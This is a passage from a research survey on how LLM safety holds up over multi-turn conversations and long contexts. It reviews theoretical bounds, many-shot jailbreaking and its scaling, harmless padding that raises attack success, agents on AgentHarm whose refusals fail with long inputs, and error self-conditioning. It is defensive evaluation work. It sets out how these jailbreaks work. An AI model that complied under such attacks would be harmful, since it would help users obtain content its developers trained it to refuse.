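Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *TRACE* what safety training on single requests can guarantee when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. They define risk as the expected number of unsafe turns in a conversation of T turns. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe turn can't exceed this number, by the union bound.

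They first prove that the training loss (the score that training tries to minimise) guarantees nothing by itself. The training data contain a finite number of requests, so an attacker can start with a message longer than any of them. Every later history includes that message, so none matches a training request. Suppose two models respond identically to all the training requests, but after any other history one always responds safely and the other unsafely. Their losses are identical because the loss depends only on the training requests, yet under this attack the first model has no unsafe turns and the second is unsafe on all T turns.

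The same construction works for a test. Two models that agree on every prompt in the test and differ everywhere else get the same score, but they can behave in opposite ways in conversations. Real models don't behave like this artificial pair, because what they learn from one request affects how they respond to similar ones. But the argument has to assume this tendency, and that assumption needs evidence.

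Li and colleagues make the assumption explicit in a theorem. It compares the model before safety training (the base model) with the model after it (the new model). At each point in a response, some of the possible next tokens would be unsafe, and the theorem follows their combined probability. It pairs a point in a conversation with a point in the training data if the request there has the same harmful aim. Four quantities then determine the result:

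| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Suppression Δ | At the paired training points, the new model's unsafe probability is at most e^(−Δ) times the base model's |
| Transfer slack ε | Moving between a training point and its partner in a conversation costs a factor of at most e^ε for each model |
| Coverage ρ | The share of the base model's unsafe probability that lies at conversation points with such a partner |
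| Leakage L | The total increase in unsafe probability at conversation points without one |

At a covered point, the bound follows in three steps. Going from the conversation to the training data costs a factor of e^ε, the training reduces the probability by a factor of e^(−Δ), and going back to the conversation costs another e^ε. So the new model's unsafe probability is at most e^(2ε−Δ) times the base model's at the same point. At uncovered points, there is no guaranteed reduction, and L accounts for any increase. Adding everything up gives

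risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε−Δ))] × B + L

where B is a "risk budget", the base model's unsafe probability added up over all the points visited. The theorem also assumes that every unsafe response contains at least one token that the tester has classed as unsafe, at a point where the base model had some chance of producing an unsafe token.

Suppose ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3 and ε = 0.5. Training has cut the unsafe probability on the training requests to about 5% of its old value, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. In conversations, the slack raises this to e^(−2), or about 13.5%. Applying that factor to the covered 80% of the budget leaves 10.8% of the total budget. The uncovered 20% remains in full, so the new model's risk is at most about 31% of the budget, plus L. Even perfect suppression would leave the uncovered 20%. If ε were 1.5, the slack would cancel the suppression, and the theorem would guarantee no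 reduction.

The budget measures how unsafe the base model would be in the histories that the *new* model reaches. These can differ from the histories the base model reaches by itself, for instance because an attacker who meets more refusals may try other messages. The worked example therefore doesn't show that training has reduced the model's risk by 69%. The budget also adds up probabilities over tokens, so it can exceed the number of turns. If B is 2, the example gives at most 0.62 unsafe turns plus L, so at most 62% of attacked conversations contain an unsafe turn if L is zero. If B is 5, the limit is 1.54, which doesn't restrict the share of conversations.

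Li and colleagues did not estimate coverage, slack or leakage for any model, so the theorem shows when training on single requests would work, but not that it has worked. The tester can also choose how closely paired points must match, and looser matching covers more points but increases ε. Conversation length matters even though T does not appear in the reduction factor, because an attack can move further from anything in the training data as it goes on, which lowers ρ and raises L. Measuring these quantities would require conversations between attackers and the new model, so the tester still needs on-policy trajectories.

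Their experiments suggest that much of the safety transfers. They trained five open models on 400 single requests, each with a good and a bad response, and then tried seven multi-turn attacks. The attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average with their training method, compared with 52% for the best alternative method on each model. But large gaps remained. After training, two single-turn attacks on Qwen-3.5-9B failed every time, while the multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded 77% of the time. The attacks differ in more than length, so the history may not explain the whole gap, but a tester who ran only the two single-turn attacks would have judged this model much safer than it was. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven alternative methods left the model more vulnerable to the multi-turn attacks than it had been before training.

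### A worst-case guarantee over many turns

*TRACE* compares two versions of a model. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead try to guarantee a minimum level of safety for one model against any attacker within stated limits. They represent each conversation history as a point in a space of states, some safe and others unsafe. The attacker sees the current state and chooses the next message from a permitted set. The conversation stays safe over k turns with probability at least pᵏ, where p is the lowest probability, over all safe states and permitted messages, that the next state is safe.

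This is the product rule with a worst-case rate, so it meets the condition about histories. But the guarantee weakens quickly with each added turn. If p is 0.95 and the developer wants 90% safety over the whole conversation, the guarantee covers only two turns.

No better general bound follows from p alone. Liu and colleagues show this with a system that has no memory. At every turn, it draws a new state at random, and that state is safe with probability p regardless of the previous state and the attacker's message. The turns are independent, so the chance of staying safe over k turns is exactly pᵏ. A better bound requires a further fact about the system, and they propose two.

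One is *safety persistence*. A safe state has a margin, its distance from the nearest unsafe state. They define β as a lower bound, over every safe state and permitted attacker, on the probability that the next state is safe and keeps a set fraction of the margin. They prove that the conversation stays safe with probability at least βᵏ, and say that this bound improves on pᵏ when β is greater than p.

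But by their own definitions, β can never be greater than p, because staying safe with enough margin is a special case of staying safe. This is true for every state and message, including the worst ones. The bound βᵏ is therefore correct but never better than pᵏ. Their example of the benefit sets β to 0.98 and p to 0.9, and reports that persistence allows five turns at 90% safety where pᵏ allows one. But if β is 0.98, p must be at least 0.98, and pᵏ then allows five turns without persistence.

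In their experiments with the old model Llama 2 7B, β does come out slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.78, probably because of how they estimated it. For each group of states, they took 100 combinations of state and message, calculated how often the model stayed safe with enough margin, and used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty range. This is a cautious estimate of an average, which can easily exceed a minimum such as p but gives no guarantee against an attacker who looks for the worst case.

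The other proposal divides the states into *modes*, which are clusters of similar conversations. For each mode, Liu and colleagues define the worst-case probability that the conversation both stays safe and stays in the mode for another turn. For each possible move between modes, they define the worst-case probability that the next state is safe. The guarantee is the product of these probabilities along the worst route the conversation could take. In their example of 20 turns, 17 turns within modes have a probability of 0.98 and three moves have 0.7:

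0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24

They compare this with 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and conclude that modes double the guarantee.

These numbers can't all describe the same system. Since p is the minimum over all turns, including moves between modes, it can't be 0.9 if some move is safe with a probability of only 0.7. The figure of 0.98 has a similar problem, because a turn that stays safely within a mode is also a safe turn. If 0.98 held for every safe state and every message the attacker may send, p would be at least 0.98 and pᵏ at least 0.67, much better than the 0.24 from modes.

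The figures 0.98 and 0.7 can both hold because the definition counts only messages that are "admissible" in the current mode. The riskier messages, which cause the moves, fall outside that set, so the example assumes that the attacker sends at most three of them in 20 turns. Proving such a limit would be very valuable, because with p = 0.7 the simple bound is only 0.0008. But the limit is an assumption, and an attacker has every reason to send the risky messages more often. Modes could also help if an attacker could never bring the conversation into the weakest one. Without such a restriction, the worst route goes to the weakest mode and stays there, where each turn is no safer than p.

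Liu and colleagues also combine persistence with modes and report that this gives the best results. Their combined formula is the mode formula multiplied by an extra β for each move. Since β is at most 1, the combined guarantee can't exceed the one from modes alone. But for Llama 2 over five turns, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone, so the two figures can't both follow from the formulas with the same estimates. The simple bound pᵏ gives 0.29 for the same case, which is safer to rely on if p is truly a worst case.

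They support their results with trials in which the models stayed safe more often than the guarantee required. Under an attack that moved gradually from harmless to harmful requests, Llama 2 stayed safe for five turns in 55% of trials. This is consistent with a guarantee of 36% but can't confirm it, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. The attack followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the model's replies.

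The formal guarantee covers only small edits to the characters of a reference message, at most five in the main experiments. For the refund agent, it would cover a scripted customer who writes "refnud" instead of "refund". A customer who invents a different story about a missing parcel is outside the guarantee from the first message.

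## Experiments on refusals as the context grows

The proofs don't establish how much a real model's behaviour depends on its history. Experimenters can measure this by keeping the final request the same and changing what comes before it. Most use a harmful request that the model refuses when sent alone, and check whether the model still refuses it after thousands of tokens of other text. Since they usually write that text themselves, most of these experiments are step-level tests with off-policy histories.

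### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies a kind that became possible when context windows grew from a few thousand tokens to a million or more. The attacker starts with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and then makes the real request. Each question with its answer is one example, or "shot".

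The main target was Claude 2.0, now a very old model. Five examples had no effect on it, but 256 worked consistently. For one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. Around 128 examples were enough to make all of these models give the harmful answers.

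To study the trend, they used the probability that a model assigns to a given harmful response. This changes measurably even when harmful responses are still too rare to appear in a sample. For n examples, they found

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

where E is an average over many requests. The left side gets smaller as the harmful response becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast additional examples work, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. If K is zero, the curve is a *power law*, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the harmful response eventually becomes almost certain. If K is 1, its typical probability never rises above e^(−1), or 37%.

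Models also improve at harmless tasks when the prompt contains worked examples, an effect called *in-context learning*. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia and logic. The attack therefore seems to rely on a useful ability, and developers may find it hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same level of harm.

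The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When all the examples came from a single topic unrelated to the final request, the attack failed.

### What a pass at five examples means

A hypothetical calculation shows why a short test can mislead. Suppose K is zero, C is 10 and α is 0.5, and consider the probability that the model gives the harmful answer to a typical yes-or-no question. A developer tries two kinds of safety training, one that doubles C and one that halves α.

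| Examples | No extra training | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

A tester who asks a model without the extra training 100 such questions, each after five examples, has about a one in three chance of seeing no harmful answers. The same model gives the harmful answer more than half the time after 256 examples. Of the two kinds of training, the one that doubles C looks about ten times better at five examples, but the one that halves α works better beyond 16.

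The real training in these experiments had an effect like the one in the column with C doubled. Both ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples raised C and left α roughly unchanged. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak". If α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same result.

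A tester who measures probabilities at several lengths can fit the curve and estimate what happens at lengths that would be too expensive to test. This is an advantage over counting passes and failures, but only if the fit is right. K sets the level the curve approaches at long lengths, and it is hard to estimate from short prompts because the other term is still much larger there. Some providers also don't give testers access to the probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models.

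The paper's most effective defence changed the prompt instead of the model. In a test using requests for help with deception and 205 examples, adding written warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. Anthropic's post attributes the 2% result to methods that classify and modify prompts, but the paper attributes it to the warnings. The researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affect ordinary use. Because the warnings made such a difference, a test score for the model alone may not apply to a product that adds such text, or vice versa.

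### Flattening the curve

Later work suggests that training can change α after all. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. They also tested *input sanitization*, in which the host removes from users' text the special tags that mark who is speaking. An attacker then has to invent substitutes.

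With the longest prompts, which had up to 48 examples, the original model responded appropriately to 54 to 79% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset and on which of two language models judged the response. After training, the range was 96 to 99%. The improvement was larger when the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. On that task, appropriate responses rose from 3 or 4% to at least 97%. After training, harmful responses increased much less as examples were added, and on some datasets they didn't increase at all. The trained model learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, though, both judges preferred the original model's replies.

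Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included attacks with substitute markers. The length of the training attacks could also matter. They trained on attacks with as many examples as they used in the tests, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. A model may learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths but not longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery project from their fitted curve that, on one dataset, the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the longest prompt they could test.

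Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the models' internal activity at the end of a fixed harmful request and plotted it on a map that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. After one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily across the map after two, four and eight examples, and lay among the harmless prompts after 16. If this activity governs refusal, a model can pass a test after four examples even though it has already moved much of the way towards complying.

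They explain the movement as a temporary form of training, in which reading harmful examples has nearly the same effect as adjusting the model to fit them. The mathematics relies on an approximation that is only accurate for small changes, so it supports the idea without proving it for long prompts. They report that adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, as a defence, greatly reduces the success of several attacks. Their explanation of why this works can't be quite right for models like Llama, which process text from left to right, because text after a request can change the response but not how the model has already represented the request.

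### Long but harmless text

In these attacks, adding examples makes the prompt both longer and more harmful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate these two effects. They took 50 requests that models refused when asked directly and placed them after up to 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. They also varied the number of examples, fitting 128, 512 or 2,048 into the same length. Attack success depended mainly on total length and much less on the number of examples. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones.

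Success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt got longer, and rose again close to the maximum length. A tester who fitted a power law to the falling part would predict that long prompts are safe. Extrapolation is therefore reasonable only if the tester has checked the shape of the curve for that model and type of context, preferably with a few very long prompts.

These results are limited because the prompt in the main experiments also contained an instruction that pushed the model towards compliance. With a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though compliance rose somewhat near the maximum length. The experiments therefore show that harmless text can strengthen an existing attack, which is less alarming than if it could cause the failure by itself.

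Comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests may help explain why Kim and colleagues found so little effect of the examples' content when Anil and colleagues found a clear one. Before this training, harmful examples made the model more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to recognise the harmful pattern without learning to refuse harmful requests after long text in general. If so, testing only the known attack would overstate how much the training had helped.

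Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, report that harmless text also raised attack success in other models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini families, and that success depended on where the harmful request appeared in the text.

A cleaner measurement on newer models comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025. As a control for their main experiment, they placed each of 100 harmful requests, word for word, at a random point in text from old books. A neutral question at the end asked the model to describe the procedure in the inserted text. They then counted the responses that did not fully carry out the harmful request:

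| Text around the request | Average of 15 models | Gemini-3-flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 55% | 100% | 100% |

Scores differed widely between models at 64,000 tokens. Without Gemini-3-flash, the average would be about 97%. All 15 models had perfect scores without the added text, so testing the requests alone could not have shown that Gemini-3-flash would get so much worse.

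The scores may still make some models look safer than they are, because a response counts as safe if the model fails to find the request. Fu and colleagues tested how well one model, GPT-oss-20b, could find requests by using harmless ones in the same way. It got 95% of them right without surrounding text and 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. Its 99% safety score at that length could therefore include responses in which it never found the harmful request.

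In the main experiment, the model had to infer the harmful aim from several passages because no single one stated it. Average safety was only 55% without added text and fell to 42% with 64,000 tokens. GPT-oss-20b could usually work out a harmless aim from scattered passages at every length, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain the drop. More reasoning before the response helped. As the text grew, GPT-oss-120b's safety fell from 92% to 63% at its highest reasoning setting and from 72% to 12% at its lowest. A long-context test result therefore applies only to the reasoning setting used in the test.

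### Agents with padded tasks

Agents accumulate long histories more easily than chatbots. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, that need several calls to simulated tools. Each task has a harmless counterpart. The researchers used the easiest version of each of the benchmark's 44 public tasks, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call. They then let the agent carry out the task, so these are trajectory-level tests with an artificial opening.

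They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to most tasks, either before or after the task description. It was one of four types:

- random tokens
- fiction, unrelated to the task
- encyclopedia articles and similar text on related subjects
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore

With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell sharply from about 80%, but Hadeliya and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the rate at 200,000 tokens. It is about 10% in their abstract and half the original rate, which would be about 40%, in their results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in their set-up. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and much more often close to its maximum length.

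A model can stop refusing because it has stopped doing anything useful, so fewer refusals don't always mean more danger. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks. Its results on harmful tasks stayed near their original level with shorter padding, then collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more concerning, even though its refusals changed less, because it remained capable and its score on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

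The study's main results on refusals come from padding placed after the request, whereas a conversation's history comes before the latest request. The padding also differs from a normal history in content. Both differences matter when applying the results to conversations. Padding placed before the task reduced the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast less than padding placed after it. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks also varied with the type of padding. It was best with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions.

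Hadeliya and colleagues also separated immediate refusals from delayed ones, in which the agent makes at least one tool call before it refuses. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total but became relatively more common with long padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for a victim's details and then declines to write the threatening message has still done part of the harm, but a test that scores only the final message would count this as a success.

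The study is also limited to four models, none from Anthropic. The easiest tasks include instructions that lay out the plan for the agent, so agents might fail at shorter context lengths on harder tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues accessed the models through outside services, which may apply their own safety filters. They judged GPT-5's refusals with a different model and a stricter prompt, so its refusal rate is hard to compare with those of the other models.

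### Refusals that come from confusion

As GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it scored even lower on these tasks but refused less often than with 200,000. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of these refusals.

An experiment with entirely harmless questions supports this suspicion. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated a long document about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked models to confirm facts that were slightly wrong, such as the width of a star. The right response was to correct the mistake. As the document grew, the models increasingly declined to answer:

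| Length of document | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 70% | 32% | 0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 90% | 22% | 4% |
| 512,000 tokens | not tested | 79% | 25% |

Eliav drew new questions for each length, which could have distorted the comparison, but the rise also appeared when Eliav repeated one fixed set of questions at every length. The models responded as though the document did not contain enough information, when it did. They rarely agreed with the false statement, so they had not simply become more willing to say yes.

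A tester who only counts refusals can't distinguish this from caution about harm. Running harmless tasks of the same length alongside the harmful ones helps a lot in separating the two. If an agent declines both equally often, its refusals are weak evidence of safety, and they might disappear when a newer version gets better at reading long text. The refund agent's refusal to pay a forbidden refund is good evidence only if the agent still pays allowed refunds after an equally long conversation.

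Developers' tests don't always isolate the effect of context length either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. The two kinds of test differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison can't show how a longer context affects the model.

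### Applying this to the refund agent

The shop could measure the effects of length and content separately by testing the same request for a forbidden refund after three histories. The first would be empty, the second a long and uneventful conversation, and the third an equally long conversation in which the agent grants exceptions to earlier requests. Comparing results from the first two would show the effect of length, and comparing results from the last two would show the effect of content. The experiments so far give good reason to expect both effects in at least some models, but no general figure for either, because the same amount of text left GPT-5.2 unaffected and nearly halved the safety score of Gemini-3-flash.

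The shop would also need to know how often its agent meets such histories. Suppose the agent never makes a forbidden payment in short conversations but makes one in 45% of conversations that exceed 64,000 tokens. If one conversation in a thousand gets that long, about 0.45 in a thousand will contain a forbidden payment, nearly half of the shop's allowance of one in a thousand. If only one in a million gets that long, ordinary customers will almost never cause the problem. None of these experiments measured how common long histories are, because the experimenters chose the lengths.

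A hostile customer can choose the length too, within the shop's limits. Anil and colleagues note that their basic attack needs direct access to the model through a programming interface, because ordinary chat products don't let users write the assistant's side of the history. The refund agent's customers could still paste an imitation dialogue into a message, so the shop would have to test that as well. It could also cap the total number of tokens across messages and tool results. If ten turns and 20 tool results normally come to about 20,000 tokens, a cap slightly above that would affect few customers, and the shop could test the agent at the longest history the cap allows.

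## Experiments on how earlier mistakes affect later steps

A tester can use the product rule to extrapolate from short runs to long ones if the per-step failure rate stays constant. It might not, because some models behave worse after a lot of text, as the experiments on long contexts show. An agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its history, which could make further mistakes more likely. Researchers have studied this effect mainly on tasks such as arithmetic and coding, where every answer is easy to check, so their results apply only indirectly to safety failures.

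### The horizon formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the product rule to a model that gets every step right with the same probability p and never corrects an error. Setting its chance of a perfect run of H steps, p^H, equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right can do 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to 50%. A model that gets 99.9% right can do 693, ten times as many, although the difference between the two is hard to see in a test of single steps. If the chance of a perfect run must be at least 99%, the first model can do only one step and the second only ten.

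### A running sum

To test whether the rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and output the new total. In the main experiment the models answered without written reasoning.

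All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even so, the chance of a run with no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain this, because a turn counted as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

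The models could look up numbers over many turns and add pairs of numbers, both almost perfectly. They made more errors when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Testing each skill separately would not have revealed this problem.

The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the history or from the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by writing the model's earlier answers themselves. When all of those answers are correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 is due to length. Making some of them wrong leaves the history just as long, so any further drop at turn 100 is due to the errors.

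Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate both as the history grew longer and as more of the answers in it were wrong. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, and the largest (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these got worse as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

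To see whether the effect also occurs outside this artificial task, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. About 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld looked like self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. This is weaker evidence than the edited histories, since an agent may also repeat a search because it can't do the task.

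### Small mistakes before a serious failure

Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a perfect run, because the product rule uses only each step's failure rate when no earlier step has failed. If one wrong total ruins the task, further wrong totals make no difference.

The effect of earlier mistakes matters more when the failure the tester cares about is rarer and more serious than those mistakes. Suppose the refund agent misreads something in 2% of its steps, which does no harm by itself. It makes a forbidden payment in 0.01% of steps before its first misreading and in 1% of steps after it. The rate at step 1 is 0.01%, which extrapolates to forbidden payments in 0.2% of 20-step trajectories. But by step 20, about a third of histories contain a misreading, so the rate is more than 30 times higher. Roughly 3.5% of trajectories would contain a forbidden payment.

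### Scoring the parts of a step separately

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined which part of a step fails first. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, it had to output a running count, a code and the sum of two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's earlier answers stayed in the history.

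In 20 runs the count was never wrong, and errors in the codes and sums showed no clear rise. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. But the later steps were harder, because a record can repeat one from 300 steps earlier only after step 300. The model also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. When the earlier record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model did not miss more duplicates late in the run than early on.

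Self-conditioning could have contributed to the rise, so Serval also looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind. It found 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. This suggests that the rate rises even without earlier errors, though eight errors are too few to be sure. The refund agent could have the same problem if a payment at step 18 depends on an identity check at step 2.

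The count turned out to be easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, it went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number. Models copy mistakes in multiple-choice tests as well. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers from seven open models repeated a wrong answer already in the context. (With four options, chance would give a third if one wrong answer had appeared, and more if several had.)

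A reminder of the correct count before every record got the model counting correctly again within two steps. With irrelevant text added, the count went wrong over 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, eight recovered for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. For the refund agent, ordinary code could record whether the customer has passed the identity check and insert the result before every step, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own earlier messages.

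### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum experiment with Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because the reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking models without this training to think step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context window.

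Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one response. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

However, reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models hard problems together with a failed attempt, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem themselves. These are the average scores on 60 competition problems from four sets, with each set weighted equally:

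| Model | Problem alone | With one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new solutions resembled the failed one in structure, even though they were trying to find a different answer. This may explain why Qwen3 did so much worse here than in the running sum, where it could easily ignore a wrong total and recalculate it from the words. When it sees a wrong solution, it may reuse the same approach.

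An earlier failed attempt had little effect on the leading models of late 2025 but was still a serious problem for open reasoning models. The experiment did not include the stronger models released since. Most of the failed attempts were off-policy, meaning that other models had produced them, and a model might be worse at detecting its own mistakes.

A reasoning model's failure rate can also depend on how much of the task remains. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a short version with 24 calculations and a long version with 48 that began with the same 24. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With GPT-OSS-20B and chains of 48 and 96 calculations, the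 gap was 31.5 points.

The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the gap for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and about half of it for GPT-OSS-20B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a long chain as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. These results show that a model can fail more often at identical steps just because the task is longer. However, they come from small models doing calculations within one response, so they don't show how an agent such as the shop's would behave.

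### Instructions given in pieces

A conversation can also go wrong because the model answers before it has all the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising documents, into short pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long someone will need to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages give how many snowballs are needed, how fast they are made and how fast they melt.

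Each of 15 models received the instructions in three ways: in full, as one message listing all the pieces, or piece by piece from a simulated user. Ten runs per instruction produced more than 200,000 conversations. The models performed about 95% as well with the list as with the full instruction, so splitting the instructions lost little information. They performed 39% worse on average when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the full instruction, even though they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as any answer was right.

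Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best-run score fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A tester who tried each conversation once could easily see only the good run. Minimizing sampling randomness made single responses much more consistent but still left a gap of about 30 points in the conversations.

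Laban and colleagues found that models often gave a full answer too early, filled in missing details with guesses and then relied on those guesses. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into eight didn't make reliability much worse. If the failure rate per turn were constant, reliability would decline steadily as turns were added, so the product rule describes this kind of failure poorly.

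Repeating the user's earlier information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the full instructions at once and 59% when it got them piece by piece. Repeating all the earlier information in each new message raised the lower score to 65%, and a single summary at the end raised it to 77%. Even the complete summary did not bring the score back to 93%, perhaps because the model's early guesses were still in the history.

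Reasoning did not help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models, and Laban and colleagues suggest that their longer replies contained more assumptions. Both are now old, but three studies from 2026 found that the problem persists:

- Li and colleagues, whose replays replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged", used the same split instructions with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. About a third of the 2,989 cases were clearly worse than with the full instruction. The size of the drop depended on the model and task, and models that did better with full instructions weren't always more robust.
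- In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users also changed their minds during the conversation. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to a single request, and on software problems GPT-5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls.
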